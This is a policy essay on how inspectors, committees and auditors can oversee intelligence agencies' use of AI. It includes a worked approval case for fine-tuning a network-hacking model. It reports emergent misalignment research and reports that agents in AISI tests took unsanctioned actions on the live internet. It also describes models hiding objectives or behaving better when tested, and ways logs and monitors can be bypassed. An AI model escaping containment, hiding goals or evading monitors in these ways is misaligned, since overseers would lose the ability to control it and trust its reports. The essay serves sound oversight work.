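| **Can demand** | Information from the intelligence agencies | Information on any agency activity he decides to review | Accounts and evidence of performance |
| **Sees** | Highly classified material, but operations only under certain conditions | Every intelligence warrant, reports of confirmed breaches, and the agencies' sites | Spending and reported results |
| **Can publish** | Reports, once the prime minister has cleared them | An unclassified version, after hearing the agency's views | An opinion in the agency's annual report |

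Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can normally examine an operation only after it has ended, and only if it is of significant national interest. The committee therefore usually couldn't examine an agency's current use of a hacking model unless the prime minister asked it to or the agency volunteered the information.

An inspector sees an agency's daily work much more closely than an audit office does, but an audit office may notice things an inspector misses, such as a payment for a model that does not appear in any request file. The audit opinion itself is narrow. In the GCSB's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the auditor examined the agency's spending statement and performance information. An agency could pass that audit while using an AI model unlawfully, provided it recorded the cost correctly.

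Unlike the Dutch supervisor, which can order an agency to stop in some cases, none of the three has that power, so an inspector who disagrees with an agency can report the disagreement but can't settle it. When Horsley questioned whether the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS) had lawfully used a group warrant against a few terrorism suspects, the service replied that it would have been "irresponsible" not to use all its powers, according to the NZ Herald.

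### New Zealand's review of AI

Horsley reviewed AI in both the NZSIS and the GCSB. He began with the rules and the published evidence. Horsley (2024), in *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation*, surveyed laws and guidance at home and abroad, the ways intelligence agencies use AI, and the problems this causes for their overseers. He drew several of those problems from a working group of oversight bodies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US:

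- Oversight bodies need staff who understand AI, but companies pay such people more, and some candidates can't get a security clearance.
- Much AI guidance exempts intelligence agencies, so an inspector may have no agreed standard to judge them by.
- An inspector can examine a tool only if he knows the agency has it, and no rule required agencies to identify analysis that came from AI.
- If a Five Eyes partner supplied the tool, the New Zealand agency itself might not understand how it works.

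The GCSB's years of hosting a foreign system make the last of these more than a theoretical worry.

The classified second part of the review covered how the two agencies assess, approve and deploy AI, what kinds of systems they use, and how they check their own compliance. In June 2026 Horsley published a three-page summary, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), which leaves out technical capabilities and operations.

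He found the same gap in approval as in Britain. New Zealand's Intelligence and Security Act does not expressly address AI. An agency can test a tool on dummy data without any authorisation. It needs a warrant to use AI in covert surveillance of a private place, but the warrant authorises only the intrusion, not the AI. The agency therefore decides for itself whether to adopt a tool.

Horsley thought both agencies had handled that decision cautiously. They had set up a group of technical, legal and other specialists to write a risk framework for AI, build a central list of the systems in use, and report to senior staff and to Horsley's office. He thought the group should identify which applications might approach or exceed the agencies' limits on acceptable risk. When he wrote, the agencies were already using AI tools, but the framework did not yet exist.

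Horsley was reassured that neither agency let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. The agencies used it to speed up slow work, such as sorting large amounts of data for analysts to examine. His evidence on human checking is weaker. He had the "impression" that both agencies understand the need for a person to verify what a machine produces, but this doesn't show that analysts always do so, and the summary reports no test of how often they caught a tool's mistakes.

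Record-keeping was the weakest area. Guidance on AI was spread across the agencies' document systems, and some documents did not explain the risks well. Horsley wants each tool to have one authoritative, up-to-date source of information that people can easily find. Without a clear record of which version of a model an agency used at a given time, an auditor can't check whether that version was approved.

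The summary contains no numbered recommendations, and the agencies do not appear to have published a reply. They told Horsley that they were fixing some of the gaps in their documents. He has since begun discussing how they will support his continuing oversight, and he argues for building oversight in now, while adoption is still early. If inspectors wait until many tools are in use, they will need logs that the tools were not designed to keep.

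Taken at face value, the review is good news about modest uses of AI, but it is much less informative about high-risk capabilities. The summary doesn't mention fine-tuning or reduced-safeguard models, and because Horsley had to omit technical capabilities, the public can't tell from the summary whether the agencies have such capabilities.

The small size of Horsley's office helps to explain why almost two years passed between the two publications. For most of 2023–24 he had three full-time investigators instead of the usual five (Horsley, in *Annual Report 2023-2024*). He was due to start 2026–27 with a deputy, a senior legal adviser, two senior investigators and a part-time office manager. In *Work Programme 2026-27*, Horsley (2026) plans to monitor AI closely with this team, which also has to review every warrant, investigate complaints and host a Five Eyes conference that "will involve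 all hands". He also plans to examine how the GCSB decides whether to use or disclose software flaws.

Australia has been quicker. In January 2024 its inspector-general wrote to six agencies to open an inquiry into their AI, and he reported that May (Jessup, 2024, *Preliminary Inquiry*). According to Horsley, the inquiry raised no concerns about legality but recommended making AI systems easier to audit. The inspector-general's office had not yet started using AI in its own core work, according to its *AI Transparency Statement 2026* (2026). Its caution is understandable, but inspectors who review records without AI will fall behind agencies that use it.

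### A committee that its subject employed

On paper, the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) is a strong auditor. Its nine members come from both Houses of Parliament, elect their own chair and routinely read highly classified material. The law lets them require information from the agencies, and in October 2025 they confirmed receiving the intelligence behind a failed prosecution over alleged spying for China (ISC's *Press Notice*, October 2025).

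The government keeps some control over who sits on the committee and what it publishes. The prime minister nominates the members, after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. The ISC's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) sets out how a report reaches the public:

1. The committee has the facts checked.
2. The agencies ask for cuts, and must show how publication would do damage.
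3. If the committee rejects a cut that an agency considers vital to national security, the agency's head has to come and argue for it.
4. The prime minister reads the report and can require the removal of material that would harm the agencies' work.
5. The committee publishes the rest, with asterisks wherever it has removed text.

The asterisks are a good idea that other auditors could copy, because they at least let readers see where something is missing.

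The committee's most serious problem was its dependence on the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office employed the committee's staff and controlled its budget, even though the committee oversees parts of that department. In May 2025 the committee's chair, Lord Beamish, said in the ISC's *Press Notice Covering the Work of the Committee* (2025) that the government had agreed in 2013 to move the committee out of the Cabinet Office and to protect its staff from interference in the meantime. He said those protections had been "comprehensively dismantled" and warned that the committee would not be able to keep operating without more money.

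The office of the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) was supposed to have the equivalent of 15.1 full-time staff and £1.84 million a year. For 2024/25 the Cabinet Office cut that to nine staff and £1.425 million, according to the ISC's *Press Notice*, December 2025. Over roughly the previous decade, annual spending by the organisations the committee oversees had risen by £3 billion. Ministers agreed to 15 extra staff shortly before the 2024 election, but officials did not act on the decision. The committee reported that these problems, together with gaps in its remit, had at times left it "unable to perform its statutory functions".

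Beamish overstated the problem when he said there was "no oversight capability" for the extra £3 billion. The committee acknowledges in its own report that IPCO and the National Audit Office also regularly see classified material. But IPCO examines the use of particular powers and the audit office examines spending, so neither would necessarily ask whether an agency should have a certain AI model at all.

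The government first replied only that it was engaging constructively with the committee. In July 2025 the prime minister met the committee, the first such meeting in more than ten years, and by December the committee was recruiting. In February 2026 minister Darren Jones told Julian Lewis, the committee's former chair, that the government had raised the staffing budget and was considering whether someone other than the Cabinet Office should employ the staff (Lewis, *Cabinet Office*, 2026). He also defended the staff's work as exemplary and the committee as strongly independent. Progress on independence has been slower than progress on funding. In April the government was still working on the committee's "operating model" and reviewing the agreement that defines its remit, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026).

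More staff may not be enough either. Dan Lomas, an academic who finds the committee's reports valuable, told The Record (*British intelligence facing 'oversight crisis' from government interference*) that the committee struggles to be heard and "needs to look at itself". It is also slow, though this is not always its fault. Its inquiry into the agencies' foreign partnerships began in October 2019 and led to a report in December 2023, after delays it blamed on the agencies and the government.

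Elections cause another gap. The committee ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024, and Parliament did not appoint a new one until 16 December. The legal power to demand information remained in force, but for more than six months there was no committee to use it.

New Zealand's inspector is more clearly separate from the government, since ministers can't direct him. Its parliamentary committee is less separate, because members who want to criticise the government's intelligence work have to do so in front of the prime minister. The GCSB's head greeted the prime minister at the start of his report to the committee in March 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Statement to the Intelligence and Security Committee by Director-General Andrew Clark*).

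### Four American proposals

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 post, lists four changes that would help auditors in the United States: comprehensive logs that count as federal records, automatic reports of suspicious AI behaviour to a court or congressional committee, better protection for whistleblowers who go to Congress, and more capacity for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to audit AI in national security.

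Forethought describes each of these ideas in about a line and doesn't say who should control the logs. The table shows the likely situation if Congress adopted the ideas without deciding this.

| Proposal | Who holds the logs? | Who can alter them? | What does secrecy do to access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs as federal records | The agency | Its system administrators | Keeps out the public and anyone without clearance |
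| Automatic reports | The agency, with copies of flagged entries going to the overseer | Administrators, and whoever sets the rules for flagging | Limits readers to cleared judges, members and staff |
| Whistleblower protection | The agency | Administrators, perhaps on the orders of the person accused | Makes it a crime to take evidence to the wrong person |
| More GAO capacity | The agency | Administrators, while the GAO can only read | Lets the president block enforcement for some intelligence records |

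### Keeping a log that the agency can't rewrite

A useful log would record who gave each instruction, which version of the model received it, what data the model read, what it produced and what actions it took. An auditor could compare those entries with the approval. If the reviewer had allowed four analysts to search government networks, the auditor could easily spot an instruction from a fifth analyst or a search of a newspaper's server.

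Making the logs federal records would help, because an agency can't lawfully destroy them without the National Archives' approval. But the agency would normally keep them on its own machines, and the president can dismiss the head of the Archives. Official status also wouldn't make secret logs public, just as it hasn't made the White House's AI framework public.

Software can make tampering with the log visible. It calculates a short code, called a hash, for each new entry from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. Each evening the agency sends the latest hash to an inspector. A year later the inspector recalculates the hashes from the full log and checks that they match the ones received. The hash doesn't disclose what the entries say, so the agency can send it without revealing an operation.

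This protects entries that someone has already made. It can't detect an instruction that never reached the log, and an agency that holds a model's weights could run a second copy on an unlogged machine. An inspector would need an independent count to compare with the log, such as the hours of processor time the agency used. People can also avoid a log by making decisions elsewhere. Paul reports in *Redactions to Mandelson files ‘too broad’, says watchdog* that the ISC criticised ministers and officials for using WhatsApp extensively for government business and leaving no audit trail for decisions.

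A complete log also creates dangers. A foreign spy who obtained it could see every question an agency's analysts had asked. The log might also preserve private messages that the agency was supposed to delete after five years, because the model had quoted them in an answer. The best compromise is probably to keep the full text for a limited period, then delete personal details but keep the user, time, model version and hash. A court or inspector could order the agency to preserve particular entries for longer.

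Logging has the advantage of barely slowing anyone's work. Forethought accepts that rules on government AI could delay its adoption and prefers rules that don't reduce capability much.

### Alerts that someone has time to read

Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people because they "think out loud" and automatically create records that other AI systems can search. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra gives this some support, since a log of actions alone would not have shown that the model suspected its permission came from an automated reply. However, a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its behaviour, so an auditor shouldn't treat a clean transcript as proof.

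The bigger practical problem is volume. Suppose an agency's staff send a model a million instructions a day, ten of them abusive. A monitor that catches 90% of the abuse and wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary instructions would send about 1,009 alerts a day, nine of them correct. Horsley's three investigators and advisers would each have to read more than 330 a day, in addition to reviewing warrants.

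Ordinary software can check whether the user, the data source and the model version appear in the approval, and it should almost never be wrong. A statute could require the agency to report any breach found this way at once. Suspicious but ambiguous instructions need judgement, so they could go into a ranked list, from which inspectors read the most suspicious and a random sample of the rest. The sample shows them what the monitor is missing.

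Whoever sets the monitor's rules can suppress its alerts, so any change to those rules should require the overseer's approval. Congress could also require the Pentagon to send an inspector the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor already produces.

Forethought suggests the alerts might go to something like the surveillance court, or to congressional committees. A court is the better choice for serious breaches because a judge can order the agency to stop, while under *Chadha* a committee can only ask questions or propose a law. Either would need permanent staff, because the judges serve in week-long turns and alerts sent only to politicians could go unread during a gap like Britain's six months without a committee.

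### People who report wrongdoing

Staff may know why the events recorded in a log happened. One of the MI5 officers who knew the truth about Agent X might have corrected the service's false account if there had been a safe way to tell a legislator.

American intelligence staff can already take an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees, but the usual route goes through an inspector general and then the head of the agency. Forethought wants reform that lets national security whistleblowers talk to Congress. A direct route to cleared committee staff would help most when the head of the agency is giving the improper orders. Secret information would stay with people entitled to read it, and the committee could then demand the relevant log entries.

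Access logs could also expose a whistleblower. If an analyst looks up a colleague's suspicious searches before reporting them, the system will record the analyst's lookup too, and the agency can find out who made it. A whistleblower protection law should therefore forbid managers from searching the logs for the source of a complaint, and the system should alert an inspector if they try.

If AI replaces many of the people who might have reported abuse, automatic reports will matter more, but monitoring software can detect only the kinds of abuse its designers thought to look for.

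### The GAO and secret programmes

The GAO works for Congress, so the president can't order it to drop an inquiry. More money would let it extend its recent study of Pentagon AI to more projects and hire people who can test a model.

Money wouldn't solve the GAO's access problem. The GAO has a legal right to agency records and can sue for them, but not if they concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A model fine-tuned to read intercepted messages would probably fall under that exception. The ISC, by contrast, had a legal right to secret material but too few people to read it.

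An audit office with full access still needs a body to report to. Britain's National Audit Office can examine spending on nuclear weapons, but Parliament has had no suitable committee to consider its secret findings. In June 2026 the government agreed to seek a new House of Commons committee to do this, according to the Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026). The prime minister would appoint the committee's members, a weakness it would share with the ISC. A similar committee for secret AI projects would be more convincing if Parliament chose the members.

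Congress could pass a statute making every approval for a high-risk capability conditional on the GAO's right to read the logs. The approval would lapse if the agency refused access. Auditors would then not have to win a lawsuit over each set of records while the agency kept using the model.

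## What reviewers need to know: a fine-tuning request worked through

Auditors can do little if the terms of an approval are vague. The following case, in which all the figures are invented, shows how much detail a reviewer needs.

A signals agency defends the networks of 14 ministries in its own country. It wants the supplier of a frontier model to fine-tune it to find weaknesses in those networks before a foreign intelligence service does. Twelve analysts would run the tuned model about 50,000 times over six months, each time on one system. An independent reviewer with technical staff decides whether to approve the request before training starts, and decides again before anyone uses the tuned model.

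### The request file

| Item | What the agency submits | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and purpose | The statute that gives it this job, and each ministry's written consent | Whether the agency may do the work at all |
| Why a weaker model won't do | Results for less dangerous models on the same sample network | Whether fine-tuning is necessary |
| Exact model version | The name, date and digital fingerprint of the weights | Which model the approval covers |
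| Training data and rewards | The source of every batch, a random sample, and the rule for scoring the model's attempts | Whether training may start |
| Safeguards changed | Every refusal, filter and monitor that the supplier would switch off, and those that would stay on | How strong the other controls must be |
| Test results | Complete records from before and after training, including failures | Whether anyone may use the tuned model |
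| Users | The names and training of the 12 analysts | Who may give the model instructions |
| Hosting and containment | Where the model runs, what it can connect to, and who can stop it | Whether a mistake could harm outsiders |
| Logs | What the system records, and how an inspector gets a copy that the agency can't rewrite | Whether auditors could check the terms later |
| Expiry and deletion | An end date, and a list of every copy to delete | How long the permission lasts, and what remains afterwards |

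The British panel's AI questions would help with the items on data, and O'Keefe's submission to Congress would include many of the others, but neither specifically covers how fine-tuning has changed the model.

To show that it needs fine-tuning, the agency tested three models on a copy of one ministry's network in which engineers had planted 200 weaknesses. The public version of the frontier model found 48 and often refused to continue. A smaller specialist model found 75, and the frontier model with its cyber filters off found 122. The last result weakens the agency's case, because a reduced-safeguard model might be able to do much of the job without fine-tuning. The agency replies that most of the 78 weaknesses this model missed were in old payroll and records software that only the government uses, so the model had probably never seen it. This is a good reason to fine-tune, and the reviewer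 can check it against the list of misses.

Hosting the model with either party carries a risk. If the supplier runs it in its own data centre, its staff could learn where 14 ministries are vulnerable. If the agency holds the weights, it could copy them or use them for something else. The agency proposes a government data centre where security-cleared supplier staff operate the machines, so that neither side can copy the weights without the other noticing. This is slower and more expensive than either alternative, but a reviewer should probably insist on it for a hacking model.

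### Narrow training can change unrelated behaviour

The items on training data and rewards matter because a model trained on bad examples of one narrow task can start to behave badly in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found it in GPT-4o after training the model to write insecure code.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended the work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these sets and asked every copy the same 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

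The copies trained on wrong answers developed the problem whatever the subject, but those trained on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, so the most harmful examples may also be the hardest for a reviewer to notice.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

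Rewards can have the same effect as examples. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model also became misaligned. The effect was stronger in a version that had never had safety training. The agency's request may carry the same risk because it would combine reward training with reduced safeguards. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the 44 questions but became more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight, so a reviewer who saw only the main score would have missed the change.

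*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that emergent misalignment isn't inevitable. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it in one run. OLMo 3 7B is much smaller, so an agency can't assume that a small model is safe. The training data may explain the difference, since bad advice also did more damage than insecure code in OpenAI's experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein still warn that a defence ministry trying to reduce a model's refusals could accidentally produce one that deceives its users.

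The agency plans to train on 9,000 examples: 3,000 reports that its analysts wrote on past weaknesses, and 6,000 worked exercises that another model generated from those reports. Whether a person or a model wrote an example may matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas questions and answers that a model generated from the same content did.

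The reviewer returns the first version of the file because it has two defects. The agency has not said which model wrote the 6,000 exercises or whether anyone checked them. The scoring rule also gives the model a point for every weakness it finds but no penalty for searching a system it was told to leave alone, so training could reward it for ignoring limits.

The agency has two analysts check a random sample of the exercises, deletes one badly written batch, and adds a large penalty for leaving the permitted systems. The reviewer then allows training to start, provided the supplier saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and no analyst uses the copies yet.

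### The same tests before and after

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends testing every fine-tuned version against a stable set of prompts covering safety, privacy, attempts to get around safeguards, and usefulness, and the test plan should do the same. If the agency changed the prompts between the two rounds, nobody could tell whether the model had changed or the test had become easier.

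The reviewer should also ask for tests that resemble the training material. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversation. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary test questions were misaligned. Adding an instruction to format answers like code raised the figure to 22.3%. In another experiment, a model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was on a fishing trip.

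These results make a quick repair less convincing. Wang and colleagues reduced a misaligned model's score to 0.1% by training it on 120 examples of secure code, but Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts related to code could still trigger bad behaviour after 10,000 harmless examples. A legitimate purpose doesn't solve the problem either. When the training prompts requested insecure code for education, the resulting model seemed fine until a test prompt mentioned education. The agency's exercises say that a ministry has authorised the search, so its testers should add that statement to some unrelated questions.

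The agency's second submission contains these results, again invented:

| Test | Before training | Fully trained model | Copy saved earlier in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses found, out of 200 | 122 | 168 | 161 |
| Runs in which it attacked a forbidden system, out of 300 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answers to 1,000 everyday questions | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmful answers to the same questions, written like training exercises | 2 | 57 | 4 |

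The fully trained model would have passed a test made up only of everyday questions. But almost every instruction from the analysts would look like a training exercise, so the last row better predicts how the model would behave at work. The earlier copy finds seven fewer weaknesses, which is a small loss given that it avoids most of those harmful answers.

Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments support this choice. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the task without measurable misalignment. But with hostile prompts, an early copy of one model did about as badly as the fully trained one. The agency also picked its copy partly for its good score on these questions, and that score may have been luck, so the reviewer should have someone test the copy again with new questions.

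### What 300 clean runs can prove

The tuned model attacked no forbidden systems in 300 runs. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If each run has a probability *p* of failure and the runs are independent, the probability that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 1% failure rate would therefore have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of completing all 300 runs without a failure.

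If 300 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free runs gives a close approximation of this upper limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this shortcut for drug trials in which no patient suffered a particular harm, and warns against concluding from such a trial that the drug can't cause it.

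| Clean runs in testing | Highest failure rate still allowed | Failures this allows in 50,000 similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

The true number of failures could be far below 500, or even zero, but the test alone can't show that. If the model had failed once in the 300 runs, the upper limit would have been about 1.6%, or nearly 800 failures.

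The calculation also assumes the runs are independent. If testers ran the same 30 tasks ten times each, they learned much less than they would have from 300 different tasks. Runs can also affect each other directly. In AISI's July 2026 tests, some agents found and used things that an earlier agent had left online.

Another assumption is that real use will resemble the tests. An analyst may give the tuned model a longer task, a new tool or a network that no tester has seen. The model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Even if the work is similar, its volume can expose rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, then uses the highest probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. The forecasts worked for volumes up to about a thousand times larger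 than the test. The agency could try this method, since going from 300 runs to 50,000 is only about a 167-fold increase, but the forecast would be unrealistic if the testers chose unrealistic tasks.

### What an outside tester needs

The agency wants the project to go ahead and the supplier wants the contract, so an outside tester should repeat the most important tests. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how audit quality changes as the auditor gets a deeper view of the model, more queries or a larger auditing program. They scored two of the audits on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

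One audit tried to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a question or substituted the model's answer to a different one. When the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no answers, the detection score stayed at about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power the auditor had. Access to the model's internal calculations raised the average score to about 0.7. The models were small classifiers, so the exact figures won't transfer to a frontier model. But the experiment suggests that a reviewer who suspects an agency of manipulating results can't solve the problem just by requesting more results.

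In another audit, researchers tried to detect lies by four large language models. Their average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer, and 0.98 with all 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Access beyond that layer added little. A third audit, which measured whether small models treated two groups differently, benefited more from data and computing power than from internal access. A tester's access should therefore depend on what the reviewer needs to know.

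There may be some questions that no tester can answer at present. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that testing behaviour can show that a model has a capability, but not that it has no hidden objective. A model that hides its objective during tests produces the same answers as a model without one. In the agency's case, someone could have trained the model to report every weakness except one that a foreign service uses. Testers could plant known weaknesses and count how many the model reports, but they would probably not discover this omission unless they happened to plant a very similar weakness.

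Seth and Sankarapu also want testers to look inside the model, partly by comparing its internal workings before and after training. Wang and colleagues found no misalignment with their 44 questions when only 5% of the training data was bad, but an internal pattern associated with toxic characters had already become more active. A similar warning could prompt the reviewer to ask for a closer look at the agency's exercises.

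An internal check can also fail. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. They cite a study in which internal lie detectors scored between 0.96 and 0.999. Goyal and colleagues' detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. The reviewer should treat an alarm from such a detector as a reason to investigate, but not take the absence of one as proof of honesty.

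Testers also need enough access and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for outside testers. At the lowest, testers can do little more than question the model and read its answers, which might suit a minor update. At the highest, they can examine the model's internal workings and get comprehensive information about it, which might suit a decision that depends on the results. The paper reports that testers sometimes get less than a week, while longer evaluations take more than 20 working days. The agency's request isn't urgent, and it involves new training and weaker safeguards, so its tester should get the highest level of access and at least 20 working days.

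A tester with a hacking model is also a security risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and logs of what testers do. A cleared tester could therefore work at the government data centre without leaving with a copy of the weights.

An outside investigation can easily have too little authority. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked in OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Such an investigation can still produce useful findings, but the agency's tester should be free to choose the questions and send results directly to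 the reviewer.

### Planning for a model that goes too far

Since the tests can't rule out 500 attempts to attack forbidden systems, the file has to explain what would happen when one occurs. AISI's August 2026 report shows why, since agents in its own tests took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates come from a single exercise in which agents had internet access and filters were turned off, so they don't predict how often the agency's model would fail.

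The agents reached outsiders through an internet connection that AISI had opened so they could download tools. None tried to break out of the environment that separated it from AISI's other systems. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI is now building monitoring that can block such actions during a test.

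For some agents, a misconfiguration made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking limits, although some agents broke them even with the correct instructions. The agency's model will face such tasks all the time, because a well-defended system may have no weakness that it can find. The model must therefore be able to report that it found nothing, and the scoring rule must not penalise that answer when it is correct.

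The agency's containment plan has five parts:

- The model has no internet access, and staff install any tools it needs beforehand.
- A gateway lets it connect only to approved ministry systems. The model can't change the gateway's settings.
- A blocked connection pauses the run until a person has looked at it. No automatic reply can restart it.
- A duty officer outside the analysts' team can stop every run at once, and practises doing so before the project begins.
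- If the model affects anyone outside the approved systems, the agency tells them and the reviewer within an hour.

This doesn't protect the ministries themselves, since a careless test could shut down a payroll system the model has permission to search. The model should work on copies of important systems where possible. On live systems, it should only look for weaknesses, and a human analyst should decide whether to test any it finds.

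### The decision

The reviewer would refuse the request if the agency had no legal authority to search the ministries' networks, if the public model had found almost as many weaknesses as the tuned model, or if the agency insisted on connecting the tuned model to the open internet, which the tests don't come close to justifying. The reviewer would return the file a second time if the outside tester had been unable to repeat the agency's results.

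Here the tester confirms the results on new questions, and the reviewer approves the earlier copy for limited use. The main benefit is clear, because that copy found 39 more planted weaknesses than the untuned model did. The main uncertainty is how often the model will try to leave its limits. Requiring 30,000 clean test runs would reduce that uncertainty but could delay the work for months, and those runs would still be only tests. The reviewer relies instead on the gateway to make most failures harmless, and starts small:

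1. The agency may use the model on three ministries' networks for two months, with a maximum of 5,000 runs.
2. Only the named analysts may use it, and two of them must approve any work on a live system.
3. The agency must tell each ministry about a weakness within two days. If the flaw is in a commercial product, the agency must report it to the manufacturer unless an independent panel agrees to a delay.
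4. The reviewer receives every blocked connection and a random sample of ordinary runs. Two unexplained blocked attempts suspend the approval.
5. When the approval expires, the supplier deletes the tuned model and its saved copies. The reviewer keeps one sealed copy for a year so that auditors can repeat the tests.

The third condition is necessary because a signals agency that also breaks into foreign networks has a reason to keep quiet about flaws.

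At a 1% failure rate, the gateway would have to stop about 50 attempts in the first 5,000 runs. If there were no such attempts, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to about 0.06%, based on real work. The reviewer could then extend the approval to the other 11 ministries with much better evidence than the original tests provided.

### Tying the approval to one model

A model's name is too vague for an approval, because a supplier may use the same name for several versions. A digital fingerprint, which is a hash of the weights file, identifies the exact version because changing even one weight changes the hash.

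1. The outside tester calculates the fingerprint of the copy it tested.
2. The reviewer writes that fingerprint into the approval.
3. Software at the data centre calculates it again whenever someone loads the model, and refuses to run a file that doesn't match.
4. An inspector repeats the calculation during unannounced visits.

The fingerprint proves only that the file is the same, not that it is safe, and it doesn't cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning sometimes produces a small file, called an adapter, that the agency loads alongside the original weights. Unless the adapter has its own fingerprint, someone could replace it and the main file's fingerprint would still match. The approval should include fingerprints of the adapter, the model's standing instructions and its list of tools.

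Compressing a model to run on cheaper machines changes the file, so the software would reject the compressed copy. This is the right result, even if it annoys an agency that only wants to save money. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, there is not yet a reliable certificate that a model's alignment survives compression or further fine-tuning. The compressed copy should go through the same tests and get its own fingerprint.

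### When the facts change

Suppose foreign hackers break into a ministry a month after the approval. If it is one of the three approved ministries, the agency can search for the flaw the hackers used without new permission. For any other ministry, it needs an extension. The reviewer could authorise this by phone for seven days, with the same model, users and gateway, and ask for written reasons the next morning. If nobody answers within an hour, the agency could start the search and report it immediately. The internet connection should stay closed, because an emergency can justify a faster decision but doesn't make the model safer. Using the model to attack the hackers' own computers would require a new approval for use, because the agency would be entering someone else's network for a different purpose, under a different law.

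**A new model version.** In the fourth month, the supplier releases a better model and offers to repeat the fine-tuning on it. This requires both decisions again, even if the agency keeps the same data and purpose, because the same exercises could affect the new model differently. The second review should be much quicker, since the legal basis, users and hosting haven't changed and the reviewer can concentrate on the differences and the new test results. The lighter Dutch-style supervision of updates would suit an ordinary model better than one with its cyber filters removed and extra training in finding ways into networks. If the agency replaces one trained analyst with another, it only needs to notify the reviewer.

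**Domestic investigations.** The police then ask to borrow the model to get into suspects' phones. The weights and the fingerprint haven't changed, so the software at the data centre would still load the model. The police still need a completely new approval for use, because almost everything else in the file has changed. The ministries consented to a search of their networks, but the suspects haven't consented, so the police would need legal authority for each intrusion. The 300 clean runs are weak evidence of how the model would perform on phones, because the testers never used any. The police might also find private messages from people who aren't under suspicion. Even if the reviewer thought a court could lawfully approve one such search, it could refuse to give the police a tool that makes thousands of them easy.
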